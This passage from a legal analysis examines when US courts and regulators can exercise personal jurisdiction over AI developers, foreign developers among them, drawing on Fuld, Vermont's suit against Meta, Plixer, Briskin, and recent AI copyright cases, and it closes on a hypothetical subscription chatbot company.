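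It also left open whether jurisdiction must be reasonable. If so, the law easily met that requirement because the country had an interest in deterring terrorism, the victims had an interest in relief, and the case did not unfairly burden organizations that had billion-dollar budgets and had defended such suits for decades. Justice Thomas, writing separately, would have settled the question. Joined by Justice Gorsuch on this point, he argued that nobody in 1791 understood the Fifth Amendment to restrict how far Congress could extend the federal courts' power.

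The facts of *Fuld* differ greatly from those of a case against a software company with American users. The majority stressed that Congress and the President had acted together on terrorism, that the law covered one narrow kind of claim, and that it named two defendants who had ample warning. It contrasted them with a "run-of-the-mill private defendant". Congress has passed no comparable law for foreign AI developers, so an agency suing one would have to argue that *Fuld* supports its case despite these differences.

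### How lower courts have applied it

The Eleventh Circuit accepted a version of that argument in July 2026 and still ruled for the foreign companies. In *Rodriguez*, the descendants of a Cuban businessman sued over a Havana cigarette factory that the Cuban government had seized in 1961. They relied on the Helms-Burton Act, which lets American owners sue anyone who "traffics" in such property. One defendant, the British tobacco company Imperial, had indirectly owned part of the Cuban cigar maker that used the factory. The other, the British advertising group WPP, had allegedly helped market the cigars, which were illegal to sell in the United States, through Twitter, YouTube and Instagram.

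Newsom reasoned that Rule 4(k)(2) extends as far as the Constitution allows, and that since *Fuld* the relevant part of the Constitution no longer requires minimum contacts. That removed the obstacle the trial court had relied on. But the judges read *Fuld* as strongly suggesting that jurisdiction must still be reasonable, and they found that jurisdiction in this case was not. The plaintiffs had a strong interest in suing, but the American interest was weaker than in *Fuld* and the burden on the companies was severe. British law also forbids compliance with the Helms-Burton Act.

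The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Eleventh Circuit Applies Fuld in Helms-Burton Case* agrees with the result but calls the reasoning "deeply problematic". It warns that the ruling turns Rule 4(k)(2) into a "superhighway" for federal claims against foreign companies. An antitrust plaintiff, for example, would no longer have to show that the defendant had any contact with the United States, and only a vague reasonableness test would protect the defendant. Congress wrote its older statutes expecting the minimum-contacts test to apply, so the post would keep that test until Congress specifically addresses personal jurisdiction, as it did for the PLO. This seems the better reading, because the drafters of Rule 4(k)(2) did not think they were abolishing the contacts requirement, and *Fuld* relied heavily on a choice that Congress and the President had made.

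The D.C. Circuit was more cautious two weeks later. Judge Millett's opinion in *Gligorov v. Nation of Brunei* (2026) upheld the dismissal of a Slovenian investigator's racketeering claims against three foreign companies linked to Brunei's government. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit on Personal Jurisdiction in Foreign-Cubed Cases*, the only American link was a meeting at a Beverly Hills hotel where the defendants allegedly plotted against him. The investigator had conceded that jurisdiction must be reasonable, so the judges did not have to decide what replaces minimum contacts. They also left open whether *Fuld*, a case about an Act of Congress, covers a "court-made rule" like Rule 4(k)(2). According to the post, the wording of *Fuld* already implies that it does.

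In another case that July, *Akhmetshin v. Browder*, the D.C. Circuit limited *Fuld* to exercises of federal power. A Russian-American lobbyist had sued a British critic for defamation in the federal court in Washington, over remarks the critic made in a New York interview. Washington isn't a state, so the Fifth Amendment governs its local courts, but Judge Walker (2026) and two colleagues still held those courts to the old minimum-contacts test, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds Fuld Does Not Apply to District of Columbia* reports. The same test bound the federal court because it was hearing a claim under local law.

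The same developer can therefore face different tests, depending on who sues and under what law.

| Claim | Whose contacts count | Constitutional limit |
|---|---|---|
| State law, in state court | That state's | Minimum contacts |
| State law, in federal court | Normally those of the state where the court sits | Minimum contacts |
| Federal law, where Congress has provided for jurisdiction | The whole country's, if contacts are needed at all | Fifth Amendment, with no settled test |
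| Federal law, through Rule 4(k)(2) | The whole country's, if contacts are needed at all | Fifth Amendment, though the D.C. Circuit has left *Fuld*'s role open |

Kang (2026), in *A New Reach for RICO and Antitrust Plaintiffs*, tells lawyers that *Fuld* matters a great deal where a federal statute authorizes nationwide service. The FTC Act has such a provision, so the FTC is better placed than any state to test how far *Fuld* goes. But the foreign companies won in both *Rodriguez* and *Gligorov*, and neither ruling supports suing a developer merely because it could foresee American users.

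### Vermont sues Meta

*Fuld* does not help state attorneys general when they enforce their own states' laws in their own courts. Vermont's suit against Meta shows what they can achieve under the older purposeful-availment test when a company treats every state alike.

In October 2023 Vermont's attorney general sued Meta and its subsidiary Instagram in a Vermont court under the state's consumer protection law. The state claimed that Meta had unfairly designed Instagram to be addictive to teenagers and had deceived the public about the app's safety. Meta is a Delaware company with its headquarters in California, so Vermont had to rely on specific jurisdiction. The complaint mentioned no Meta office or employee in the state. Meta had not designed Instagram there, and it had made many of the disputed statements to Congress in Washington.

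According to the State of Vermont's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), more than 40,000 Vermonters aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month between July 2020 and June 2021, and more than 76,000 aged 18 to 24 did so in a later period. Most of them used it daily. At times, teenagers and young adults in Vermont used Instagram more per person than those in any other state.

The trial judge refused to dismiss the case but let Meta appeal at once, because courts around the country disagreed about jurisdiction over online businesses. On 29 August 2025 the Vermont Supreme Court ruled for the state. It relied on *Keeton v. Hustler Magazine* (1984), in which a New Yorker sued an Ohio magazine company for libel in New Hampshire. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed that suit because the company sold 10,000 to 15,000 copies a month in New Hampshire and so had "continuously and deliberately exploited" the state's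 market.

The Vermont judges thought Meta had done the same. It had made contracts with tens of thousands of Vermont users and collected their data. It had sold advertising to Vermont businesses that wanted to reach local teenagers, and had studied how Vermont teenagers used the app to keep them on it longer. The court considered this more than making an app that "happens to be accessible in Vermont". Meta objected that users chose to sign up, as Mrs. Donner had chosen to move to Florida in *Hanson*. The court answered that a user's choice to sign up isn't decisive when the company then solicits business from that user.

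The judges applied *Ford* and found that Vermont's claims were related to Meta's contacts with the state, without requiring strict causation. Vermont was challenging how Meta increased use of the app there. Where Meta's executives spoke did not defeat the deception claim, because a company that has built a local market can expect customers there to rely on what it says about its product.

Meta's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* asked the U.S. Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. Meta argued that the Vermont court had relied on a "forum-agnostic" business model instead of looking for local conduct. Nearly every online company gathers data, has terms of use and sells advertising in the same way everywhere, and Meta argued that if this were enough, companies like it would face general jurisdiction in all fifty states. The petition cited a Fifth Circuit libel case against HuffPost, in which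 the court held that a website showing advertisements to all visitors had not targeted Texas. It listed the supreme courts of Nevada and Iowa on the other side, which had recently let their states' attorneys general sue TikTok on reasoning close to Vermont's.

Meta's claim about general jurisdiction is exaggerated. Under *Bristol-Myers Squibb*, an Ohio teenager with no connection to Vermont could not sue Meta there, however many Vermonters use Instagram. Under Vermont's theory, Meta would have to answer in each state for harm to that state's residents, as Ford must. Meta had a better point about the study of teenagers. Its *Reply Brief for Petitioners* noted that, by the state's own account, the study was a national analysis that tracked the same measures for each state. The study would not satisfy a judge who, like the Texas Supreme Court in the Rotax case, wants evidence that a company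 singled out one state.

The State of Vermont replied that the courts Meta cited had applied the same test to different facts, and that no decision lets a company escape a state's courts by doing the same thing in many other states. It also pointed out that Meta had shortened a key sentence from the Vermont ruling. Meta quoted the court as writing that the company had an incentive to design Instagram "in a way to … increase advertisement revenue", omitting the words "increase Vermont user engagement to", which supply the local connection Meta said was lacking.

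Vermont also argued in its brief that a state suing under its own statute is a "coequal sovereign" with no clear alternative if it cannot use its own courts. Suing in another state's courts would require it to submit to the authority of an equal. Federal trial courts normally cannot hear the case, because Congress has not given them power over a state-law dispute between a state and a citizen of another state. The U.S. Supreme Court could, but it prefers to leave such cases to trial courts, as it did in the Lake Erie pollution case that Justice Brennan cited in *World-Wide Volkswagen*.

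Meta answered that Vermont had not raised this argument in the courts below and had cited no authority for relaxing a defendant's protection when the plaintiff is a government. It added that Vermont could sue in California, where nearly thirty states had joined a federal case against the company. Under current law, Meta was right that the test is the same for every plaintiff. *International Shoe* was a state's claim for unpaid contributions, and the Court did not relax the test for the state. But a foreign developer could not make Meta's argument about California because it has no American home state. An attorney general who loses on jurisdiction in their own state may therefore have no other American court in which to bring a state-law claim.

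In May 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the Vermont ruling stands.

Company A's eleven Vermont subscribers give it much weaker ties to the state than Meta has. If it had 40,000, the state could cite contracts, payments and usage records, and perhaps a sales report that breaks customers down by state. Unlike Meta, it would have no Vermont advertisers, but paying customers are arguably a more direct contact. Company B has no contracts with its Vermont users and no records of what they do, so little of the Vermont court's reasoning would apply to it.

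### Laws written around use or foreseeable harm

At that stage, Meta did not dispute that Vermont's law could apply to it. Some American laws apply almost as broadly as a foreseeable-use test would.

The FTC Act is the main federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Since 2006, its ban has covered practices in foreign commerce that "cause or are likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury within the United States" or involve "material conduct" in the country. Either is enough, so the FTC can apply the Act to a developer that did all its work in Paris if injury in the United States was reasonably foreseeable. For unfair competition, the Act generally requires more than foreseeable injury. The practice must have a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American commerce. Congress made the 2006 clause temporary and in 2020 extended it to September 2027.

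The clause does not mention personal jurisdiction, so if the FTC sues the Paris developer, the judge has to decide separately whether the court has power over it. Before *Fuld*, foreseeable injury would not have been enough, for the same reasons as in *World-Wide Volkswagen* and *Walden*, although the FTC could count the developer's contacts with the whole country. The FTC can now argue that the Fifth Amendment requires less. The developer would answer that Congress wrote the clause when everyone assumed that minimum contacts applied, and that making a practice illegal doesn't settle who must appear in court.

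The result matters more for the FTC Act than for most federal laws. Courts presume that Congress legislates only for conduct inside the country, which the Transnational Litigation Blog calls a "backdoor requirement for minimum contacts". So a suit over wholly foreign conduct often fails even if the court has power over the defendant. But the presumption gives way when Congress clearly provides otherwise, as it did in the FTC Act's 2006 clause. Personal jurisdiction is then one of the few remaining limits.

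*Fuld* may also affect investigations, because the FTC can enforce its document demands abroad only as far as due process allows. Due process used to require minimum contacts with the United States, but the Supreme Court has declined to define the standard that now applies.

Texas went further toward basing coverage on use. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans, among other things, AI systems intentionally built to encourage self-harm. It applies to anyone who does business or advertises in Texas, develops or deploys an AI system there, or "produces a product or service used by residents of this state". The last category doesn't require that the producer sought Texan users, or even foresaw them. Read literally, it would cover Company B if one Dallas resident ran its model.

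The legislature gave the Act about the broadest reach it could. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot correct. Because the claim arises under state law, Rule 4(k)(2) is unavailable, and the case would normally stay in a Texas state court. The attorney general would then have to satisfy the Texas Supreme Court's rule from the Rotax case, which is one of the narrowest tests of power over a defendant.

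A further question is whether a state may regulate a developer in Seoul at all. The *Fuld* majority wrote that only the federal government has extraterritorial authority. The Transnational Litigation Blog's page *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* calls that statement "demonstrably wrong". States sometimes apply their laws to conduct elsewhere that harms people within their borders. Even if Texas may do so, its courts still need power over the developer, as *Hanson* shows.

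The Texas clause still has some use because it covers developers that Texas courts already have power over for another reason, such as a headquarters in the state, deliberate business there, or consent.

### Consent as a way around the test

A defendant can consent to a court's power over it, and some governments try to obtain that consent in advance, for example through registration. Every state requires companies from elsewhere to register before doing certain kinds of local business, and usually to name a local agent to receive court papers.

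In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co.* (2023), a former railroad mechanic sued in Pennsylvania over cancer that he blamed on chemicals he had handled at work in Ohio and Virginia. The railroad was a Virginia company, and the claim had nothing to do with its Pennsylvania business. But the railroad had registered in Pennsylvania, where the law treats registration as acceptance of general jurisdiction. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that this did not violate due process, relying on a 1917 decision about an insurance company that had accepted a similar condition in Missouri.

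Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but doubted that the law was valid under the Constitution's separate limit on how far a state may burden commerce between states. He saw little legitimate state interest in hearing an outsider's claim over events elsewhere. The Court did not decide whether the law exceeded that limit. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, objected that a state could now get around the limits on general jurisdiction simply by declaring that companies had consented. She noted that Pennsylvania was the only state whose statute expressly gave registration this effect. New York's highest court had decided in 2021 that registering there is not consent to general jurisdiction.

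A state could impose a narrower requirement, that AI developers serving its residents register and accept its courts only for claims under its AI law. Alito's objection would then mostly disappear, since the state has an obvious interest in enforcing its own law for its own residents.

Foreign carmakers must designate an American agent to receive official notices and court papers before they import vehicles, and the EU's AI Act makes many foreign providers appoint a representative in the Union. An agent in Washington would have spared the FTC its trouble over the subpoena it mailed to Saint-Gobain in Paris. But naming an agent does not give a court power over the company unless the law clearly makes the appointment an agreement to be sued. A bill first introduced in Congress in 2009 would have done that for foreign makers of many kinds of products, but it did not pass.

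Congress can also try to infer consent to jurisdiction from conduct, as it did with the PLO in a 2019 law. The Supreme Court upheld that law without deciding whether the PLO had actually consented, so the case offers little support for the idea that a government can treat any company as having consented. A federal law that treated every foreign developer with American users that way would cover many ordinary private companies, whereas the Court emphasized how few defendants the 2019 law covered.

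All these schemes are hard to enforce against a foreign developer that ignores the duty to register or appoint an agent. That developer has not consented to jurisdiction, and the regulator must ask a court to make it comply. The developer can then contest the court's jurisdiction, and the purposeful-availment test applies again. Registration therefore works best on companies that want something the government can withhold, such as permission to import goods or a public contract. A developer that only posts weights on a foreign website may not want anything like that.

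## Models served through an API or an app

A developer that sells access to a model it runs itself wants customers in the forum and deals with them directly. When somebody in Ohio types a question into Company A's chatbot, Company A's own computers produce the answer. By contrast, Asahi's valves and Rotax's engines reached their users through other companies, and Samsung did not sell its batteries to the people they burned.

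Several federal appeals courts agree that a company does not make deliberate contact with a state merely because people there can open its website, but they disagree about what more a plaintiff must show. Most of the argument is about what the company knew about its users in the state, what it earned from them, and whether it could have turned them away.

### A German company with 156 American customers

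Scrutinizer GmbH of Kassel, Germany, sold an online service that checked customers' software for bugs and security holes. Customers signed up on an English-language website, and the checks ran in a computing environment that Scrutinizer controlled, much as Company A's model runs on Company A's machines.

In most other respects, the business was European. Customers could pay only in euros, and the standard contract required disputes to be heard in German courts under German law. Scrutinizer had no American office, phone number or agent, did not direct advertising at the United States and sent no employees there on business. But between January 2014 and June 2017 it sold its service to 156 American customers in thirty states for a little under $200,000.

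Plixer, a Maine company that owned the American trademark "Scrutinizer", sued for infringement in federal court in Maine. The trial judge thought two Maine customers, who had paid €3,100 in total, were too few for jurisdiction based on Maine alone. Because the claim arose under federal law, Rule 4(k)(2) let the judge count customers in all thirty states. In *Plixer International, Inc. v. Scrutinizer GmbH* (2018), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, held that the customers nationwide were enough for jurisdiction, though it called the case "a close call".

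The court rejected Scrutinizer's argument that it had only put a product into the stream of commerce. It reasoned that distributors can carry a maker's goods to markets the maker did not expect, but Scrutinizer's service went only to customers Scrutinizer had accepted. Scrutinizer also argued that its American customers had come to it of their own accord. The court answered that Scrutinizer had knowingly served them for three and a half years, so it could not call the contact involuntary.

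Scrutinizer's last argument was that it had not targeted the United States in particular, which Justice Kennedy would have required in *Nicastro*. The First Circuit treated Justice Breyer's narrower opinion as controlling and found the regular course of sales that Breyer had found lacking in *Nicastro*. The court compared Scrutinizer's figures with two earlier rulings. Oregon's highest court had accepted about 1,100 battery chargers, worth some $30,000, as a regular course of sales. A federal judge in New Jersey had rejected fewer than ten sales worth less than $3,383.

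The judges also counted against Scrutinizer its failure to design its site not to deal with American users, or to post a notice that the service was not for them. They called that failure, together with the company's substantial American business, "an objective measure of its intent". Scrutinizer objected that blocking technology is imperfect, but the judges pointed out that it had been able to give Plixer a state-by-state list of its customers.

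Failing to block users does not by itself create jurisdiction, or almost every website in the world would be open to suit in the United States. It mattered in Scrutinizer's case because the company also had paying customers and knew where they were. The First Circuit said it was deliberately avoiding broad rules, and it later dismissed a trademark suit against CarData, a Toronto software company. The plaintiff had relied partly on CarData's dealings with American customers through its website, according to Justia's *Internet Law Opinion Summaries*.

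### Shopify and a phone in California

Brandon Briskin, a California resident, used his iPhone to buy something from an online merchant that processed payments through Shopify, a Canadian company. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), he alleged that Shopify had tracked his location, collected data on his payments and behavior, and built a profile of him without his knowledge. A trial judge dismissed the suit for lack of personal jurisdiction, and a three-judge appeals panel agreed.

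Eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbors, reheard *Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025), and ten sided with Briskin. The earlier rulings were consistent with a 2020 precedent that required "differential targeting", meaning that a website had to focus on the forum more than on other places. The judges overruled that precedent. Public Citizen, whose lawyers worked on Briskin's side, reports in *En Banc Ninth Circuit Rejects Differential Targeting Requirement for E-Commerce Personal Jurisdiction* that an interactive platform now aims its conduct at a state when its contacts there are its own choice and not "random, isolated, or fortuitous", even if it seeks customers nationwide.

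Shopify argued that it treated every place alike. The majority thought that accepting this argument would leave a company operating everywhere "jurisdictionally nowhere" except at home, a phrase that Clark Hill's *Ninth Circuit expands specific jurisdiction for e-commerce platforms* (2025) discusses. According to Sheppard Mullin's *Ninth Circuit En Banc Reverses Panel Decision*, Shopify was tied to California because it took, kept and sold personal data from people it knew were there.

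Judge Callahan, the only dissenter, objected that the majority had created a "traveling cookie rule", a phrase also used in Reed Smith's *Ninth Circuit overrules differential targeting personal jurisdiction standard*. A cookie is a small file that a website leaves on a visitor's device. Her phrase recalls the *World-Wide Volkswagen* majority, which refused to let liability to suit travel with a car. *Walden* also partly supports her objection, because Shopify's software would have collected the same data if Briskin had been shopping in Nevada.

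The objection is strongest where a company deals with a user only once, through another company's store. Company A, by contrast, has a continuing contract with each subscriber, usually has a billing address, and decides every month to keep serving them. Even a judge who agreed with Callahan about cookies could consider this a deliberate contact.

*Briskin* may be worse for developers of free chatbots. Briskin did not pay Shopify for a subscription, and Shopify's commercial gain came partly from his data. A developer that trains its next model on conversations with its free chatbot, or sells advertisers access to the users, could find it difficult to argue in California that it gains nothing from them.

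### How much a company has to know

*Briskin* requires that the company knew or should have known about its customers in the state. The three judges in the Ninth Circuit's *Freeman v. 3Commas Technologies OU* (2026) disagreed about how to prove this. Customers had sued 3Commas, an Estonian company that makes cryptocurrency trading software, in California over a data breach, and two of the judges let the case go ahead.

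The plaintiffs relied partly on 3Commas's contract with Cloudflare, a San Francisco company that helps keep websites running. The contract provided for California law and courts. They also cited 3Commas's privacy policy, which had a section on California residents' rights and mentioned no other place's legal requirements, and evidence that the company could see users' internet addresses and charged value added tax according to location. 3Commas disputed that it could tell which users were Californians, but at that stage the court had to resolve factual disputes in the plaintiffs' favor.

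Judge Miller dissented. He accepted *Briskin* but read it as a case in which the company knew where the plaintiff was. These plaintiffs had not alleged that they gave 3Commas a billing address, paid California sales tax, or even connected from a California internet address rather than through a virtual private network (VPN), which relays a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere. He would have let them amend their complaint, which they had drafted before *Briskin*.

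The majority asked whether 3Commas knew that it had Californian customers, while Miller asked whether it knew about these particular customers. The difference matters to a regulator because an attorney general sues on behalf of all the state's residents and will often have no single customer to point to. The majority's test therefore suits the state much better, but *Freeman* is unpublished and does not bind later panels.

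The Ninth Circuit went further in *John Doe 1 v. Fenix International Limited* (2026), again in an unpublished ruling but without a dissent. The plaintiffs claimed that Fenix, the British company that runs the subscription site OnlyFans, had broken a California law on automatic renewals. According to the complaint, Fenix had more than 10,000 California subscriptions and made $400 million a year from the state's consumers. The judges held that Fenix had expressly aimed its conduct at California because it had organized its sales to invite orders from there and had built the capacity to fill them. Unlike the *Freeman* majority, they found the sales sufficient without a privacy notice or a supplier's contract. They sent the case back for the trial judge to decide on relatedness and reasonableness.

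### The gun listings in New Hampshire

In *Stokinger v. Armslist, LLC* (2026), the First Circuit distinguished a service that people in a state could use from one that its operator knows they do use. Armslist, a Pennsylvania company, runs a website where people list guns for sale. Kurt Stokinger, a Boston police officer, was shot in 2016 with a gun that a buyer had found on the site and bought in New Hampshire in 2015. He and his wife sued Armslist in New Hampshire for negligence, among other claims.

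They first pointed out that sellers labeled each listing with its state, buyers could filter by state, and the site had a page advising sellers to post where they and the gun were located. The judges said this showed only that the site could be used for sales in New Hampshire, as it could in every other state. The chance that residents would use it was a "broad and generic degree of foreseeability", which is not enough on its own.

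But the couple also had evidence that from 2018 the site carried about 16,000 listings a year for guns in New Hampshire. The judges held that this evidence, together with the site's design and advertising income, could show purposeful availment. Armslist now had reason to know that people were using its site to sell guns in New Hampshire, and it had built the filter that steered buyers to those sellers. The judges added that a company that deliberately targets one state still does so if it targets others in the same way.

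This may not save the couple's case, because the listings came years after the sale and the shooting, and the court doubted that the claims related to them. Eric Goldman's blog (2026) titled its post on the ruling *Another Confusing Internet Jurisdiction Opinion*. The timing matters for AI companies because their user numbers can change greatly within a year. If a chatbot had a few dozen users in a state when it harmed one of them, its popularity there when the state sues may be irrelevant, unless the suit concerns conduct that continued.

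*Stokinger* also describes a 2024 Third Circuit ruling that shows how much can depend on the version of the test. A company had secretly tracked visitors to its website. Under the *Calder* version, the plaintiff had not shown that the company aimed the tracking at the visitor's state. Under the ordinary purposeful-availment version, the court had no doubt that the company had entered the state's market, partly because it sold pizza to residents through the same site. A regulator suing a chatbot company should therefore prefer to frame its case around the service the company sold, especially outside the Ninth Circuit.

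### AI developers who contested jurisdiction

The first two AI cases concern American companies that objected to being sued in another state, and their facts differ widely. Dow Jones, publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, and the owner of the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in New York for copying their articles into its "answer engine", a search tool that writes answers from other people's web pages. Perplexity, a San Francisco company, argued mainly that the publishers' claims had too little connection with what it did in New York.

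Judge Failla of the Southern District of New York rejected that argument in *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). Taking the publishers' allegations as true, she found that Perplexity did business in New York much as a traditional company would. It had registered and rented an office there, and it employed its chief strategy officer and other staff in the state. It also recruited college students to promote it on New York campuses and ran a web page inviting people to "Discover New York with Perplexity". She considered the quality of these contacts as well as their number, according to MLex's *Perplexity AI fails to escape US copyright claims in New York federal court* (2025). She also found it reasonable to make Perplexity defend the case in New York, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025).

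With that much evidence, the judge did not have to decide whether New Yorkers' use of the service would have been enough on its own. Hardly any such evidence would be available against Company A, which has no American office.

Eight music publishers sued Anthropic in Tennessee in 2023 for using song lyrics to train its Claude models, which they said would reproduce the lyrics on request. In June 2024, a federal judge in Nashville held in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* that the publishers had not shown that Anthropic expressly aimed its conduct at the state.

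The publishers relied on Tennessee residents' ability to open accounts and use Claude, and on Anthropic's staff and customers there. Three of the company's 261 employees, including its head of product, lived in Tennessee. The judge noted that Anthropic allowed them to work from home but had not recruited them to build business in the state. Three Tennessee companies had allegedly bought access to Claude for their own software. The judge thought an older ruling did not help the publishers, because it concerned a contract dispute between longtime business partners and this was a copyright case. Claude could also answer questions about Nashville hot chicken, but material on that subject was a small part of a training set of more than a trillion units of text.

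Cleary Gottlieb's *Anthropic Wins Transfer to California in AI Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) reports that the judge transferred the case to California, where Anthropic has its headquarters. A foreign developer has no home state to which a judge could transfer a case. In a copyright suit, though, plaintiffs could try to base jurisdiction under Rule 4(k)(2) on the developer's customers across the country.

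In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the Chinese group behind Hailuo AI, which makes images and short videos from written instructions, for producing near-copies of Darth Vader, the Minions and other characters. The defendants were MiniMax; Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi, which the studios called its parent; and Nanonoble, a Singapore company.

The complaint, Disney (2025), lists a wide range of the developer's contacts with the United States. The studios alleged that the group sold Hailuo through Apple's and Google's app stores, priced it in dollars and took payment through Stripe, a San Francisco company. They said that Cloudflare kept copies of the videos on servers near American users. They also cited an English-language website, a promotional event held with a California company, advertisements for the app as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket", and applications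 to register "MiniMax" and "Hailuo" as American trademarks.

Judge Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case in May 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, he required minimum contacts with the country as a whole and found that the application to register MINIMAX was enough at that stage. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) gives the same ground and attributes the filings to Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the record contained "competing evidence" on jurisdiction, which he had to resolve in the studios' favor for the time being. The studios may therefore still have to prove the contacts later.

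The judge therefore did not hold that American use of Hailuo was enough for jurisdiction, although *Briskin* binds federal courts in California and the studios alleged a large American business. The group's structure may explain why the trademark mattered. According to AI Law Wiki's *Disney Enterprises v MiniMax*, Nanonoble did not contest jurisdiction. The studios alleged in their complaint that subscribers paid Nanonoble and that Apple's store listed it as the app's developer. Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi could argue that another company had dealt with the customers, but it had applied for the MINIMAX trademark in its own name.

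A trademark filing is good evidence because the company makes it voluntarily. An applicant tells the American government that it is using a name in American commerce or intends to, and asks for American legal protection. The MINIMAX application dates from 5 August 2024, more than a year before the suit, according to TrademarkDir's *MINIMAX Trademark*. Scrutinizer also applied for an American trademark, but only after Plixer sued, and the First Circuit said that this confirmed its interest in the market but was not decisive. However, a filing does not show how many Americans use the product. A developer could file without having any American customers, and the absence of a filing does not mean that it has few.

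### What each contact proves

Paid accounts are the best evidence because they show both knowledge and profit. A billing address strengthens this evidence because it places the customer in a particular state and the company has to process it. An IP address is weaker evidence because it gives only a rough location, which a VPN can falsify. Judge Miller would apparently have reconsidered his dissent if the plaintiffs had alleged that they gave 3Commas billing addresses, so this evidence might satisfy judges on both sides of that case.

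Sales through an app store are harder to classify because the U.S. Supreme Court has not answered Justice Breyer's question about intermediaries such as Amazon. A developer whose app sends each request to the developer's own computers still serves the customer directly, even if the store collects the money. The studios also argued that MiniMax accepted the jurisdiction of California's courts when it agreed to Apple's and Google's terms. But the studios described that agreement as covering the group's relationships with the two stores, and it is not clear why a film studio could enforce it.

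A company's terms of service raise the same difficulty. Hailuo's terms sent disputes to American federal courts or the courts of Singapore, and the studios argued that this was consent. In *Plixer*, the German clauses did not protect Scrutinizer because Plixer had never signed the contract. By the same reasoning, the studios should not be able to enforce Hailuo's clause as a contract. Courts can still treat such clauses as evidence. The trial judge in *Plixer* thought Scrutinizer's choice of German law showed it knew it was reaching beyond Germany.

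Many developers publish a list of supported countries. Judges have not settled how to treat these lists, and the closest rulings, both discussed in *Stokinger*, concern drop-down menus. In one, a South Carolina couple booked a Marriott hotel room on a website that let them choose their state from a list. The Fourth Circuit thought the list showed the site was "accessible to all but targeted at no one in particular". In the other, the Federal Circuit refused to infer contact with Kansas from the state's inclusion in an address menu without evidence that anyone there had bought anything.

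A list of nearly every country in the world resembles those menus. A list of twelve countries that includes the United States shows that the developer decided to serve Americans, and a launch announcement for the American market would show it more clearly. A developer can help its case by leaving the United States off the list, which has the same effect as the notice that Scrutinizer never posted.

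How much marketing in the local language counts depends on the language. English is weak evidence that a company wants American customers, because people use it for business all over the world. The Texas Supreme Court made this point about Rotax's website, and Scrutinizer's site was in English too. Dollar prices strengthen the evidence a little. Prices in euros weaken it, although the court still found jurisdiction over Scrutinizer, which used them. Advertising that names a place, such as Perplexity's New York page, is much stronger evidence. Language may be more useful to a foreign regulator whose country's language is less widely spoken, since a developer that translates its app into Estonian can have few markets in mind besides Estonia.

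Contracts with American cloud companies are common and, for most claims, unimportant. The *Freeman* majority compared 3Commas's contract with Cloudflare to the franchise agreement in *Burger King*, because both chose the law of the forum. But Burger King was suing on its agreement, while Cloudflare had no part in the dispute between 3Commas and its customers. Miller thought that the contract alone could not create jurisdiction and that the plaintiffs had not connected it to the breach. This seems right unless the contract is part of the wrong. A claim that Company A left chat logs exposed on a rented server in Virginia would be connected to Virginia. The studios in the MiniMax case tried to make such a connection by alleging that Cloudflare's American servers stored and displayed the infringing videos.

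Privacy notices deserve less weight than the majority gave them in *Freeman*. Miller accepted that a promise to comply with a state's law is some evidence of doing business there, but he noted that most online companies include similar language about California and about the European Union's data-protection law. If a notice could establish jurisdiction, companies that tell Californians their rights would be more exposed to it than companies that ignore the law. A notice is more useful to a regulator as support for other evidence. A company with thousands of Californian accounts and a notice addressed to Californians cannot easily claim that it didn't know about them.

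### Blocking users, and users who get around it

The First Circuit said in *Plixer* that a company's attempt to keep Americans out would surely be relevant to whether it intended to serve them. A developer that refuses American internet addresses and payment cards has stayed out of the American market, which the Supreme Court recognized in *World-Wide Volkswagen* as a way to avoid American courts.

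Blocking only some places can strengthen the case for jurisdiction in the others. *Plixer* cites a 2010 case in which Illinois sued a New Mexico company that sold cigarettes online to every state except New York. The Seventh Circuit counted the exception against the company because it showed that the company knew how to avoid a state's courts and had not tried to avoid those of Illinois. The Texas Supreme Court rejected a similar argument against Rotax, but Rotax was obeying sanctions and sold through a distributor, while the cigarette company shipped directly to Illinois.

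No geographic block stops every user, but a user who lies about their location is responsible for their own presence in the forum. Mrs. Donner's move to Florida did not give that state jurisdiction over her Delaware trustee, even though she had not hidden the move. A developer that took reasonable care to block users in the forum would also lack the knowledge that *Briskin* requires.

A developer that finds out and does nothing is in a weaker position, as Samsung was in Minnesota. Samsung could not take back a battery that a vape shop had already sold, but Company A can close an account at any time.

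### Company A with 40 accounts, with 40,000, and behind a block

Suppose a subscription to Company A's service costs $20 a month. The company promised to delete its users' conversations after thirty days but kept them. Ohio's attorney general sues it in Ohio under the state's consumer law, and the FTC is considering its own case under the FTC Act.

In the first case, Company A has 40 accounts in Ohio, which together pay $9,600 a year. It has never advertised in the state, and all of the customers found the service themselves. Company A knows their billing addresses, and the claim concerns their own contracts, so Ohio can easily show relatedness. Ohio's difficulty is the small number of accounts. Forty is many more than the two in Maine that the *Plixer* trial judge found insufficient, but far fewer than Oregon's 1,100 battery chargers. The Nashville judge was not persuaded by Anthropic's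 three business customers. Company A would probably win in Ohio, although Ohio could reply that the company knowingly renewed all 40 contracts every month. Company A could easily lose in California on the same facts, since the *Freeman* majority mentioned only that "at least some" of 3Commas's users lived there.

The FTC would have a much stronger case for jurisdiction than Ohio. If Company A's customers are spread across the country in proportion to population, forty customers in Ohio would mean about 1,100 nationwide, paying some $260,000 a year. Company A would then have about seven times as many customers as Scrutinizer had, and would earn more from them in one year than Scrutinizer earned in three and a half. The FTC could meet the old minimum-contacts test without relying on *Fuld*.

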